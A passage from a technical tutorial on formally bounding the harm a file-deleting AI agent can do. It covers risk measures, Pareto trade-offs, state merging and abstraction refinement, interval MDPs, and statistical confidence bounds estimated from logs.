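The expectation on the right is the average harm in excess of z. An ordinary worst-case query can compute the maximum of this average over all users if the state tracks harm up to z. In the ten-folder session with z = 20, the worst-case expected excess is 0.85. Dividing by 0.1 and adding 20 gives 28.5, the exact value.

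Counting repair as negative harm would make such calculations much harder. *Positivity-hardness results on Markov decision processes* (2023) shows that deciding whether CVaR can pass a threshold is then at least as hard as the Positivity problem, which is to decide whether every term of a linear recurrence sequence is non-negative. No general algorithm for the Positivity problem was known when the paper appeared.

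*Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) shows how to approximate threshold probabilities, quantiles and CVaR with less computation. The entropic risk measure is (1/λ) ln E[e^(λH)], where a larger λ gives more weight to severe losses. A tool can update it step by step, because the exponential of a sum is a product. It also gives a sharper version of Markov's inequality, P(H ≥ t) ≤ E[e^(λH)] / e^(λt). With the best choice of λ, the bound on the probability of 30 or more units of harm in the ten-folder session is 0.22. The bound from the expectation is 0.33, and the true probability is 0.07.

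Penalties for deviation from the average, which are common in finance, can make an agent pass up a safe gain. Suppose an agent frees 0 or 10 gigabytes with equal probability, and after freeing 10 it could safely free one more. If its score is the mean minus 0.1 times the variance, freeing the extra gigabyte lowers the score from 2.5 to 2.475, so the agent doesn't free it. *Risk-averse optimization of total rewards in Markovian models using deviation measures* (Baier, Piribauer and Starke, 2024) shows that variance penalties have this fault in general, and that counting only deviations below the mean doesn't fix it. A penalty on the average absolute deviation avoids the fault if its weight is at most one half. A penalty for falling short of a fixed threshold also avoids it, and is easier to compute.

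### Harm against usefulness

An agent that never deletes anything satisfies every limit on deletion harm, so we need to weigh harm against usefulness. Suppose the user approves every plan, and the agent can delete the files, archive them or skip the job. Deleting frees 1 unit of space and has an expected harm of 1. Archiving frees 0.6 units and has an expected harm of 0.2. Skipping the job frees no space and has an expected harm of 0.

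None of these options is better than another on both usefulness and harm. Joining the three points gives a Pareto curve, on which more usefulness always means more harm. The agent reaches the points in between by choosing between options at random. With a harm limit of 0.5, it does best to delete in 37.5% of jobs and archive in the rest, which frees 0.75 units on average. This satisfies the limit, but users whose files the agent deletes face five times the expected harm of the others.

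*Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking* (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker, 2012) computes such curves by weighting each objective and optimising the weighted sum with value iteration. If harm has a weight of 1 relative to usefulness, archiving scores highest, at 0.4. Deleting scores highest if the weight is below 0.5, and skipping does if it is above 3. Each run finds a point on the curve and a line that no strategy can cross, and further runs narrow the gap between the two. The method was up to 150 times faster than linear programming in the paper's tests. The drone study's trade-off between mission time and entries into restricted zones is a curve of the same kind.

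These curves assume that one party makes all the open choices. If the user's decisions are open too, the worst-case usefulness is 0, because a user can always cancel. A designer can still plot worst-case harm over all users against usefulness for a user who approves everything. In this example, this plot has the same three points, but in general the two values come from different user strategies and need separate queries for each agent design.

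## Does a bound survive when states are merged?

Analysts of real agents have to merge states because the full model is too large to build. A worst-case bound still holds after merging if the merged model allows every behavior of the original. Replacing several outcomes with their average breaks this condition, and the computed worst case can then be far below the real one.

### How quickly states multiply

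The file-deletion model has four states, but each detail an analyst adds multiplies that number. If the agent works on ten folders at once, each in one of the four states, there are 4¹⁰ combinations, or about a million. Recording how many revisions each folder has left, from zero to five, raises the total to about 63 trillion. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, call this exponential growth the state space explosion problem.

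Language-model agents are a far more extreme case, because what the agent does next can depend on everything in its context. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) shows that a language model is a Markov chain whose states are all the texts that fit in its context window. With a vocabulary of T tokens (words or parts of words) and a window of K tokens, it has about T^K states. The paper estimates that GPT-3 (2020) has about 10^9632 possible transitions, while its training data contained about 5 × 10¹¹ tokens.

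Most of those texts are nonsense. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) estimates that on the order of T × b^(K−1) are meaningful, where b is the number of tokens that can sensibly come next. Even with b = 10, a window of 2,048 tokens allows more than 10^2000 meaningful texts, and the agent's full state also includes the files on the drive.

### Merging with predicates

Predicate abstraction merges two states when each of a chosen set of statements, called predicates, has the same truth value in both. With n predicates, there are at most 2ⁿ merged states, however many states the original model has.

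Suppose the full model records the stage of the job, every file in the current plan and which of those files people still use. An analyst keeps three predicates: "a plan is under review", "the plan lists a file that people use" and "the job is over". Only four of the eight combinations of true and false can occur, and they are the four states of the running example. A plan that lists 40 unneeded files and one that lists 400 both become "good plan".

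If the analyst drops the second predicate, "good plan" and "bad plan" also merge into a single state called "under review". Approving a plan in that state sometimes does 10 units of harm and sometimes none, so the analyst has to decide how the merged model should represent the harm.

### What makes an upper bound sound

A merged state B is a set of original states, and δ(s, a)(B) is the total probability that action a leads from s into B. The merged model gives a sound upper bound if, for every original state s and every action a available there, the merged state containing s offers a choice that does at least r(s, a) units of harm and leads to each B with probability δ(s, a)(B). The merged state may also offer other choices.

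This is enough because a strategy for the merged model can imitate any strategy σ for the original. A history of merged states can correspond to several original histories, so the imitation makes each choice at random, with the probability that σ would make it given the merged history so far. By induction on history length, every merged history is then as likely as it was under σ. The imitation does at least as much harm as σ, so the merged model's worst case is at least as high as the original's. Researchers say that the merged model simulates the original.

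For example, the expected harm is 1.9 with the user who returns a good first draft and approves everything else. At the first review, the imitation of this user asks for a revision with probability 0.9 and makes a harmful approval with probability 0.1. At the second, it makes a harmless approval with probability 0.9 and a harmful one with probability 0.1. Its expected harm is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 10 = 1.9, the same as the user's.

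In the merged example, the sound choice is to keep both outcomes of approval as separate options. If m is the worst-case expected harm under review and x is the worst case while drafting, the equations are

m = max(0, 10, x), x = m,

and the smallest solution is 10. Averaging the outcomes instead lowers the worst case to 1, which is right only for users whose decisions are unrelated to the quality of the plan.

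The sound bound of 10 is exact here, but it can be loose. If the user can only approve or cancel, the true worst case is 1. With at most two revisions, it is 2.71. The merged model gives 10 in both cases because it no longer includes the fact that only one plan in ten is bad, so its worst strategy can treat every plan as bad.

### Exact and nearly exact merging

Merging states does not change the bound if the states combined into each merged state offer the same choices, and each choice has the same harm and the same total probability of moving to each merged state. This relation between states is called probabilistic bisimulation. For Markov chains, the corresponding condition is lumpability, which *The Critical Horizon* (2026) traces to a 1960 book by Kemeny and Snell.

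In the running example, all good plans are bisimilar because approving any of them does no harm, and revising any of them produces a fresh draft with the same chance of being bad. Good and bad plans are not bisimilar, because approving them does different amounts of harm.

Whether all bad plans are bisimilar depends on how much harm each one does. Suppose half of them do 2 units of harm and half do 18. The average is 10, but a user who can tell them apart will keep asking for revisions until they get one that does 18. The worst case is then 18, so a four-state model that uses the average understates it by almost half.

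Exact merging is rarely possible because it requires probabilities to match exactly. If asking for a revision leads to a bad plan with probability 0.100 after a short plan and 0.101 after a long one, an analyst can't merge the two review states exactly. *The Critical Horizon* points out that an exact merging always exists if the merged model is allowed to be large enough, but that model may be little or no smaller than the original.

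Merging states that are only nearly alike introduces an error that can build up along a run. Starre, Loog and Oliehoek (2022), in *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a bound for discounted totals. Suppose harm per step lies between 0 and 1, and merged states differ by at most η in harm and in each transition probability. The worst strategy found in a model with n merged states then falls short of the true worst case by at most

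(2η + 2λ(n − 1)η) / (1 − λ)²,

where λ is the discount factor. With η = 0.001, four merged states and λ = 0.99, this comes to 79. The largest possible total is 100, so the bound says almost nothing, even though the merged states differ by only a tenth of a percentage point.

### Separating the user's choices from the merging

The sound merged model gives a worst case of 10 both with unlimited revisions and without revisions. A user can do that much harm with unlimited revisions, but the true worst case without them is 1. An analyst who sees only the 10 can't tell which situation applies.

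*Game-based Abstraction for Markov Decision Processes* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2006) solves this by turning the merged model into a stochastic game. One player makes the choices that merging created, and the other makes the choices already in the system. In the merged review state, the first player chooses whether the plan is good or bad, and the user then chooses among the actions for that plan.

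Let μ be a strategy for the merging player and β one for the user. The true worst case lies between

sup_β inf_μ E_{μ,β}[H] and sup_β sup_μ E_{μ,β}[H].

The merging player works against a harmful user in the lower bound and helps that user in the upper bound. The best case is bounded below by inf_β inf_μ and above by sup_μ inf_β.

Kattenbelt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2010) prove these bounds for probabilities and for expected totals up to a target in *A Game-based Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes*. They build an imitating strategy like the one above, but for both players. They assign an infinite total to any run that never reaches the target, so in the example it is easier to bound the probability of a bad deletion and multiply by 10.

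The merging player can minimize harm by always supplying a good plan, in which case no user can do any harm. It can maximize harm by supplying a bad plan that the user approves, which gives a harm of 10. The true worst case is therefore between 0 and 10, a range that covers every possible value. The best case is exactly 0, because the user can cancel whatever the merging player does. If the analyst splits the merged state back into good and bad plans, the merging player has nothing left to decide, and both bounds on the worst case become 10.

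Other merges loosen the bounds much less. Suppose the user can only approve or cancel, and the analyst merges bad plans that do 2 units of harm with those that do 18, but keeps good plans separate. The lower bound is then 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 and the upper bound is 0.1 × 18 = 1.8, while the true value is 1. The gap is only 1.6 because the model still includes the fact that nine plans in ten are good.

Kattenbelt and colleagues also tested a hand-chosen partition on a protocol that assigns network addresses. The original model had 838,905 states and the merged one had 881. The longest expected time to get an address was 8.2252 seconds in the full model, and the game gave a lower bound of 8.1231 seconds and an upper bound of 8.3047. The size of the merged model didn't depend on how many addresses were available.

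Earlier tools for merged MDPs, such as RAPTURE and the first versions of PASS, gave only an upper bound on the highest probability. This is enough to show that an agent meets a harm limit. To show that it breaks the limit, PASS had to find a set of runs whose combined probability was too high, and then check that the original system could produce them. A game also gives a lower bound, and if that is above the limit, it shows that the agent breaks the limit without a search for such runs.

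### Splitting states until the bounds meet

The gap between the bounds also shows which merged states to split. Kattenbelt and colleagues start with a coarse partition into the initial state, the target states and everything else. They build the game, compute both bounds and stop if the gap is small enough. Otherwise they look for merged states in which the merging player chooses differently for the two bounds, split those states and repeat.

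In the example, the merging player chooses a good plan for the lower bound and a bad one for the upper bound, so the method splits the review state to separate good plans from bad ones. Splitting never loosens the bounds, and every round splits at least one state, so the loop always ends if the model is finite. The bounds for the initial state may stay the same for several rounds and then change suddenly, because some splits improve only the bounds for other states.

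The results below come from a version that, when splitting a state, considers every optimal choice of the merging player. It stopped when the bounds were within 0.01% of each other.

| Model | Original states | Merged states | Rounds | Time for refinement | Time for PRISM on the full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network address assignment | 2,092,513 | 855 | 128 | 3,300 s | 270 s |
| Shared network channel | 2,221,189 | 3,176 | 267 | 3,580 s | 134 s |
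| Wireless network | 1,295,218 | 3,605 | 406 | 4,625 s | 90 s |
| Randomised agreement protocol | 1,257,216 | 4,144 | 1,027 | 34,133 s | 14,956 s |
| FireWire leader election | 84,152 | 5,572 | 2,379 | 7,681 s | 25 s |

The merged models were 15 to about 2,400 times smaller than the originals, but checking the full model was quicker in all five cases. The prototype built the full model first and then merged its states, which took most of the time on the larger models. For address assignment, constructing the merged models took all but 13 of the 3,300 seconds.

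These experiments show that small, accurate merged models exist, but not that refinement saves time. To handle a model too large to build, a tool has to construct the merged version directly from the system's description. *Game-Based Probabilistic Predicate Abstraction in PRISM* (Kattenbelt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) does this for models written in PRISM's language, and later work applied the same approach to network programs written in C.

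*Fast Computation of Conditional Probabilities in MDPs and Markov Chain Families* (2026) extends refinement to the probability of one event given another. The usual rule for deciding what to split requires values that these queries don't provide for every state. Instead, the method finds the states where the merged model's strategy makes inconsistent choices and splits the one farthest from the start.

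### Averages depend on who produced the logs

The refinement loop needs an original model, or at least a precise description of one. For a language-model agent, an analyst may have only logs of past sessions. The obvious approach is then to group similar situations and count what happened next, which replaces the open choices with averages.

Suppose the logs cover 1,000 plans, 900 good and 100 bad, and past users cancelled 80 of the bad plans and approved the rest. The logs then contain 920 approvals, including 20 bad deletions with a total harm of 200, so the recorded harm per approval is 200/920, or about 0.22. A merged model that uses this figure also has a worst case of 0.22, but the expected harm is 1 for a user who approves everything and 10 for the worst user.

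Larger logs from the same users would still give about 0.22. Starre and colleagues show that a merged model learned in this way weights each original state by how often the action was taken there. Bad plans make up 2.2% of approvals in the logs, but they make up 10% for a user who approves everything and 100% for a user who waits for a bad plan before approving. Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026), in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, note that any set of weights yields a valid merged MDP, so the original system does not determine which weights to use. Keeping both outcomes possible covers every weighting.

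The rate at which the agent drafts bad plans doesn't have this problem, because it is 10% whether users are careful or careless, as long as the agent drafts every plan in the same way. An analyst can estimate that rate from the logs and keep good and bad plans as separate states, which gives the correct worst case of 10. But someone has to judge the cancelled plans too, because an analyst who identifies bad plans only by the damage they did would find 20 of the 100.

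A product change can have the same effect as a change of users. If a new button lets people approve plans without opening them, harm per approval could rise from 0.22 to 1 even though the agent hasn't changed.

### When the merged state leaves out too much

An MDP relies on the Markov assumption that the current state and action determine the probabilities for the next state, regardless of earlier history. Merging states can break this assumption even if the original model satisfies it.

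Suppose the user first chooses whether the agent should clear the user's own folder or the whole drive. Plans for the folder are never bad, but one in five plans for the whole drive is bad. After the agent drafts a plan, the user can only approve or cancel. Half of past users chose each option and all of them approved their plans, so the average harm per approval is 0.5 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.

If the merged model has one review state for both options and uses this average, its worst case is 1. The true worst case is 2, which occurs when the user chooses the whole drive and approves the plan. The result of approval depends on a decision made two steps earlier, which the merged state doesn't record. Vereecken and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which the probability that an action leads from a merged state to a particular next state is 1 after one history and 0 after another.

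*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits Markov chains to traces of language-model agents and tests for this kind of dependence. It compares a chain in which the next state depends only on the current one with a chain in which it also depends on the previous state. The simpler chain is kept unless the extra parameters improve the fit enough. Another test compares the time to success in the fitted chain with that in the traces.

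Both tests could miss the problem in this example. The state just before review is always "drafting", so looking one step further back doesn't help. The fitted chain also reproduces the overall rate of bad deletions in the logs, so the pattern of successes matches too. The tests check whether the chain describes past runs well, which is reasonable for estimating reliability with the same users, but a worst-case bound must also hold for a user who always makes the riskier choice.

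Merging also makes the usual formulas for sampling error unreliable. Starre and colleagues show that successive samples from a merged state may not be independent. They prove a replacement for these formulas, but it guarantees only that the estimate is close to the average for the behaviour that produced the data.

### Memory, predicates or wider bounds

There are three main ways to repair the model, and in this example all of them can give the right answer:

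| How the model treats the review state | Worst case | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the earlier choice and averages harm over the logs | 1 | No |
| Ignores the earlier choice and allows either outcome | 10 | Yes |
| Ignores the earlier choice and allows a 0–20% chance of a bad plan | 2 | Yes |
| Remembers the previous two states | 2 | Yes |
| Records whether the plan covers the whole drive | 2 | Yes |

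Adding memory means including the last few merged states in the current one. *Memory-dependent abstractions of stochastic systems through the lens of transfer operators* (2025) develops this method for systems with continuous states, where dividing the space into regions breaks the Markov assumption in the same way. The method doesn't require knowing which facts matter, but the model grows quickly. With 20 merged states, remembering the last five allows up to 3.2 million combinations. If the agent asks several questions between the user's choice and the review, five may not be enough.

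*Data-driven memory-dependent abstractions of dynamical systems via a Cantor-Kantorovich metric* (2024) limits this growth by adding memory only in some parts of the model. It proves that every sequence the original system can produce remains possible in the merged one. This does not bound expected harm, because the probabilities of those sequences still come from sampled runs.

A well-chosen predicate adds far fewer states. "The plan covers the whole drive" at most doubles the number of states, and it works however long ago the user made the choice. Finding the right predicate is difficult. *ATLAS* (2026), which learns models of agents from their traces, looks for hidden states automatically by separating histories that lead to different later behaviour. It can detect only differences that appear in the traces.

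Methods that choose what an agent should remember may not preserve a bound on harm, because they aim to preserve task success. Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, search for short programs that summarise an agent's history, and judge a summary by whether the agent still completes its tasks. Their summaries reduced the average input by up to 71% on one benchmark and 57% on another, with nearly the same success rate. But a file-deleting agent might free just as much space with a summary that omits who owns each file, even though the harm from deleting a file depends on its owner.

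Widening the bounds replaces an average with a range that covers all the merged states. In the example, the chance of a bad plan is 0 for the user's own folder and 0.2 for the whole drive, so the range is 0 to 0.2. The analyst needs to know both figures, or at least a safe upper limit. Without one, the range is 0 to 1 and the bound goes back to 10.

Ranges can also add up harms that never occur together in a real run. Suppose clearing only the user's own folder does 1.5 units of harm because the drive stays nearly full. The true worst case is still 2, from clearing the whole drive. The model with the range gives 1.5 + 2 = 3.5 because it allows a user to choose the safer option and still face the higher risk of a bad plan, a combination that the predicate rules out.

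The bound also depends on how the merged model represents uncertainty. Suppose one draft in ten lists either a contract or a thesis, each worth 10 units of harm, and another one in ten lists either a spare photo or a spare video, whose loss does no harm. The merged model doesn't record which file of each pair the draft lists. An interval MDP gives each of the four outcomes a probability between 0 and 0.1, with a total of 0.2. In the worst case, the contract and the thesis each have probability 0.1, so approving the plan has an expected harm of 2. A set-valued MDP instead assigns probability 0.1 to each pair and leaves open only which file it is, which gives the correct figure of 1. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025) proves that both kinds of model can give sound bounds, and that the set-valued kind is never less precise for the same partition of the states.

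None of these repairs covers behaviour that is missing from both the logs and the analyst's description of the system. Hajnorouzi and colleagues warn that records of human behaviour may lack rare safety-critical actions, and that a model learned from limited traces may omit relevant behaviour. They also can't guarantee that repeated refinement of their driver model converges, whereas Kattenbelt and colleagues can guarantee that their refinement ends because they have a complete finite model to check each split against.

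## What if the probabilities are estimated from data?

In the file-deletion model, 10% of the agent's plans are bad, but an analyst usually has to estimate such a rate from a sample. Suppose someone checks 50 plans and finds 5 bad ones. The estimate is 10%, but an agent with a true rate of 20% would produce 5 or fewer bad plans in about one such sample in twenty. If the user can only approve or cancel, that agent's worst-case expected harm is double the model's figure.

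A safer method replaces the estimate with a range that probably contains the true rate, and takes the worst case over both the range and the users.

### From counts to ranges

Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple range. If k of N independent drafts are bad, then with confidence at least 1 − δ the true rate is at most

k/N + √( ln(1/δ) / 2N ).

For 5 bad drafts in 50 and δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.1 + 0.173 = 0.273. The 95% confidence means that if many analysts each checked 50 drafts, at most 5% of them would compute a limit below the true rate.

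| What the analyst knows | Highest rate of bad plans | Worst case, approve or cancel only | Worst case, two revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is exactly 10% | 0.100 | 1.00 | 2.71 |
| 5 bad in 50, Hoeffding | 0.273 | 2.73 | 6.16 |
| 5 bad in 50, Clopper–Pearson | 0.199 | 1.99 | 4.86 |
| 500 bad in 5,000, Hoeffding | 0.117 | 1.17 | 3.12 |

A hundred times as much data makes the margin ten times smaller. A better formula also reduces it. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any quantity between 0 and 1. The Clopper–Pearson method uses the exact distribution of a count of yes-or-no outcomes, so it gives a lower limit for the same 50 drafts. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) calls the statistics in leading tools for learned MDPs "quite naive" and surveys tighter inequalities.

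A full model has many estimated probabilities, and the bound is guaranteed only if all their ranges are correct at once. *Verified Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Parker, 2025) describes the usual solution, which is to divide the permitted error probability among the estimates. With 100 pairs of states and actions and a total error probability of 5%, each pair gets 0.05%. The Hoeffding margin for 50 observations then grows from 0.173 to 0.276, a modest increase for a requirement 100 times stricter.

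Getting 50 observations of every pair is harder. Suppose a backup may restore the files after a bad deletion, reducing the harm from 10 units to 2. The 50 test drafts include only 5 bad deletions, and the backup works after 3 of them. For a user who approves everything, the estimated expected harm is 0.1 × (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10) = 0.52. If each range gets half of the 5% error, the bad-plan rate could be 0.292 and the backup might never work, so the bound is 2.92. The higher bad-plan rate alone would raise the expected harm to 1.52. Five observations can't rule out that the backup never works, and allowing for that nearly doubles the figure. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a related difficulty, that an agent's own actions influence the data it observes. Here the users' decisions also influence the data, because users who cancel every bad plan produce no data on backups.

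### The worst probabilities and the worst user together

A model with such ranges is an interval MDP. For each state s and action a, let Q(s, a) be the set of probability distributions over next states that stay within the ranges and sum to 1. The worst-case expected harm is then the smallest non-negative solution of

V(s) = max over a in A(s) of [ r(s, a) + max over q in Q(s, a) of Σ q(s′) · V(s′) ].

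The outer maximum picks the most harmful intervention, and the inner one picks the least favourable probabilities. Value iteration works as before, with one extra calculation per action.

That calculation is easy. Suppose a draft is good with probability between 0.8 and 0.95, mildly bad with probability between 0.02 and 0.15, and severely bad with probability between 0.01 and 0.10. Approving a mildly bad plan does 2 units of harm and approving a severely bad one does 18. We first give each outcome its lowest probability, which uses up 0.83, and then give the remaining 0.17 to the most harmful outcomes first. The severe outcome gets 0.09, which brings it to its limit of 0.10, and the mild one gets the other 0.08. The expected harm is 0.10 × 18 + 0.10 × 2 = 2. Using the upper limits for both harmful outcomes would give 2.1, but the three probabilities would then sum to more than 1.

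Small ranges in the probabilities can change the result a great deal. Volk and colleagues let each die probability in the Orchard board game vary by up to 1/36 either side of 1/6. The best achievable chance of winning was 0.631 with a fair die, 0.4315 with the least favourable die in that range, and 0.7961 with the most favourable. This effect is larger than that of the player's strategy.

Someone following their tutorial to compute a harm bound could easily choose the wrong setting. Storm's "robust" setting chooses probabilities within the ranges to counter whoever is maximising, while its "cooperative" setting chooses them to help. A worst-case harm query maximises harm, so the cooperative setting is the safe one. With 500 bad plans in 5,000, a range of 0.083 to 0.117 and two revisions, the cooperative setting returns 3.12. The robust setting returns 2.28, which is below even the 2.71 from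 the plain estimate.

### When one unknown number appears in several places

The equation sets the probabilities for each state and action separately, an assumption called (s, a)-rectangularity. This can loosen the bound when the same unknown quantity affects several parts of the model.

Suppose that between 10% and 30% of old files are still needed, and the agent handles two of them. It deletes one, which does 10 units of harm if somebody needs the file. The drive is full, so keeping the other does 10 units of harm if nobody needs it. If the true share is θ, the expected harm is 10θ + 10(1 − θ) = 10, whatever θ is. The interval MDP returns 3 + 9 = 12 because it uses 30% for the first file and 10% for the second, even though a real drive can't have both shares at once.

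Parker gives two engineering examples of such shared parameters: the fault rate of a processor that runs several tasks, and the ocean currents that affect an underwater vehicle along its route. Dropping the rectangularity assumption would make the bound tighter, but *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) notes that the problems become harder to solve. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Ou and Bi, 2024) proves that the problem is NP-hard without any rectangularity, so an efficient general method is unlikely.

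The assumption does not change the worst case in the file-deletion example. With two revisions the model has three drafting states, and a higher rate of bad plans is worse in all of them, so the worst-case rate is 0.273 in each. Volk and colleagues point out that an interval MDP also gives the same expected totals whether the worst rate stays fixed or changes from one visit to the next. If the agent drafts in the same way in all three states, the analyst should still pool their data, because three small samples would give three wider ranges.

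### Outcomes missing from the data

With unlimited revisions, the worst case is 10 if bad plans have any positive probability, because a patient user can wait for one. If bad plans are impossible, it is 0. The exact probability doesn't matter, so an analyst who has seen one bad plan needs no more data to know that the worst case is 10.

An analyst who has seen no bad drafts is in a much worse position. After 50 good drafts, the estimated rate of bad drafts is 0, and a model built from the counts has a worst case of 0. But at 95% confidence the data are also consistent with any rate from 0 to 0.058, and the worst case over that range is 10. More good drafts lower the top of the range but never bring it to 0, so the safe answer remains 10.

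*Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer et al., 2026) makes the same point with a coin. The probability of eventually tossing heads is 1 if heads is possible and 0 otherwise, and no finite run of tails can show which is true. A guarantee for runs of unlimited length therefore requires an assumption that doesn't come from the data. The analyst can assume either that they know which transitions are possible, though not how likely they are, or that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability. If that minimum is 0.01, 299 good drafts in a row are enough to rule out bad plans with 95% confidence. If it is one in a million, the analyst needs about three million. For an agent that writes its plans with a language model, it is hard to see what would justify any particular minimum.

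The usual definition of an interval MDP requires the analyst to decide whether each transition is possible. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a transition either doesn't exist, with both ends of its range at 0, or has a lower end above 0. Laplace smoothing, a common way to keep an unseen transition in the model, adds a small number, often 1, to the count of every transition that the analyst believes possible. For 50 good drafts and no bad ones, the estimated rate of bad drafts becomes 1/52, or 0.019. With unlimited revisions, this rate gives the correct worst-case expected harm of 10. With two revisions it gives 0.57, while the top of the 95% range gives 1.65, so smoothing can't replace the range.

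Logs are also poor evidence of what an attacker could make happen. *Adversarial Robustness Verification and Attack Synthesis in Stochastic Systems* (Oakley, Oprea and Tripakis, 2022) distinguishes attacks that only shift the probabilities of existing transitions from attacks that add new ones. In a wireless protocol, for example, an attacker who controls a receiver can send false acknowledgements, so that the sender skips the transmission. The file-deleting agent's logs might never show a deletion without a review, but someone who takes over the approval service could cause one, and ranges around the probabilities of the observed transitions don't cover that possibility.

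### Rare and severe harm

Even when the analyst knows that a rare outcome is possible, its probability is hard to estimate by sampling. Suppose testers run the agent 3,000 times without a catastrophic deletion. The 95% upper limit on the probability of a deletion is 1 − 0.05^(1/3000), or about 0.001. If a deletion would cause a loss of 1,000,000 units, the expected harm could still be about 1,000. Hoeffding's inequality gives a much looser limit of 0.022, which allows an expected harm of 22,000. Even with the tighter limit, the testers would need about three million runs without a deletion to bring the bound on expected harm down to 1 unit.

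The average harm and the spread in those 3,000 runs are both 0, so a textbook margin of error based on the spread is also 0. But an agent with a true failure probability of 0.0005, and therefore an expected harm of 500, would complete 3,000 runs without a failure more than one time in five.

One difficulty is that harm, unlike a probability, has no natural maximum. Legay, Sedwards and Traonouez (2014), in *Lightweight Monte Carlo Verification of Markov Decision Processes with Rewards*, point out that the standard limits on absolute error don't apply to totals with no maximum, and they use a limit on relative error instead. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, first bound the total that a run can accumulate and then apply methods for bounded quantities. They also report that many tools use unsound statistics and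 give wrong answers more often than their stated error rates allow. An analyst who sets the largest possible loss at 10,000 because nobody has seen a larger one is only assuming that larger losses can't occur.

A model can reduce the number of tests if the catastrophe requires several separate failures. Suppose it happens only when a plan lists the company archive and an automatic filter then fails to block the plan. The testers could spend 1,500 runs on drafting and 1,500 on giving the filter dangerous plans. If neither part fails in these runs, the testers can be 95% confident that both failure probabilities are at most 0.0025. The product is about 0.000006, so the expected harm is at most 6 units instead of 1,000. This works only if the dangerous plans in the test resemble those the agent would write, because the bound depends on how often the filter fails on the agent's own dangerous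 plans, which nobody has seen.

### How small errors grow along a run

A probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee has two parts, an error ε and an error probability δ. The computed value is within ε of the true one, except with probability at most δ over the sampling. For a Markov chain, and so for an agent with one fixed kind of user, the simplest way to get one is to simulate whole runs and count. This is called statistical model checking. Legay and colleagues give the standard sample size for estimating a probability,

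N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²),

which is 18,445 runs for an error of 0.01 and 95% confidence. The number doesn't depend on how many states the system has.

Estimating each transition probability and then solving the model is more flexible, since the same model can be used for many queries, but small errors can build up. Suppose that at every step the agent deletes a needed file with probability 0.001, finishes safely with probability 0.001, and otherwise continues. It deletes a needed file in half of all runs. If the analyst estimates the two probabilities as 0.0005 and 0.0015, each is off by only 0.0005, but the computed probability of deletion is a quarter instead of a half.

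Bazille, Genest and colleagues (2020), in *Global PAC Bounds for Learning Discrete Time Markov Chains*, prove a limit on this growth. Let η be the largest total error in the probabilities out of any one state. Let c be the lowest probability, from any state where the outcome is still undecided, of leaving the undecided states within ℓ steps. The error in the probability of reaching the target is then less than

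ℓ × η / c.

In the example, ℓ = 1, η = 0.001 and c = 0.002, so the limit is 0.5, twice the actual error of 0.25. The limit is large because the agent usually takes hundreds of steps to finish. To guarantee an error below 0.01 here, the analyst would need η below 0.00002.

For one kind of query, where every trace ends either in a failure or back at the starting state, the errors cancel out and the failure probability in the learned chain equals the fraction of traces that failed. Learning the whole chain then takes no more data than estimating that single probability. Bazille and colleagues also show that no method can guarantee a small error for every formula of linear temporal logic, a language for requirements on whole runs, because some formula will always magnify a tiny error in one transition probability. They do give a guarantee for a more limited logic, if the analyst knows which transitions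 are possible.

For MDPs with discounted totals, Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, determined how the required data grow. With n pairs of states and actions and a discount factor λ, the number of samples is proportional to

n × ln(n/δ) / ((1 − λ)³ × ε²),

and they prove that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Raising λ from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the effective length of a run ten times longer and the number of samples a thousand times larger. Their result assumes that the analyst can test any action in any state directly. With ordinary logs, rarely visited states make things worse.

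### Testing a sample of users

Simulation can also work without a learned model in an MDP if something determines the user's choices in each run. Legay and colleagues pick strategies at random and identify each by a single number. A hash function turns that number and the history so far into the next choice, so the program never has to store the strategy as a table. The program simulates many strategies, drops the less harmful half, and uses the remaining runs on the rest.

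Comparing many strategies requires only moderately more runs per strategy. Estimating a probability to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes 18,445 runs for one strategy, and about 53,000 runs per strategy when comparing 1,000. But the result covers only the strategies that the program tried. If the worst user must make the right choice out of three in each of 20 review states, a random strategy matches that user about once in 3.5 billion attempts. The highest harm found this way is evidence that a design is dangerous, but it isn't an upper bound, so most work on guarantees for MDPs estimates the transition probabilities and solves an interval MDP.

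### Stopping when the answer looks good enough

Those methods usually sample some runs, compute the ranges, solve the interval MDP, and repeat with more data if the gap between the lower and upper bounds is too wide. A 95% range is valid for a sample size chosen in advance, but these methods stop when the result looks favourable. With the usual formulas, if the range is checked after every sample, it will eventually exclude the true value with probability 1. Kueffner and colleagues reviewed seven earlier methods with this structure and found that six reused the full confidence in each round, which invalidates their proofs. The seventh divided the confidence correctly on paper, but a bug in its code kept it from doing so in practice.

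The simplest repair is to fix a schedule of checks and give each a share of the permitted error. If check number i gets the share 6/(π²i²), the shares never add up to more than 1. Suppose an analyst has seen 5,000 drafts by the tenth check, and 500 were bad. The upper limit on the rate of bad drafts is then 0.128 instead of 0.117, and it is valid even if the analyst stopped because the result looked good.

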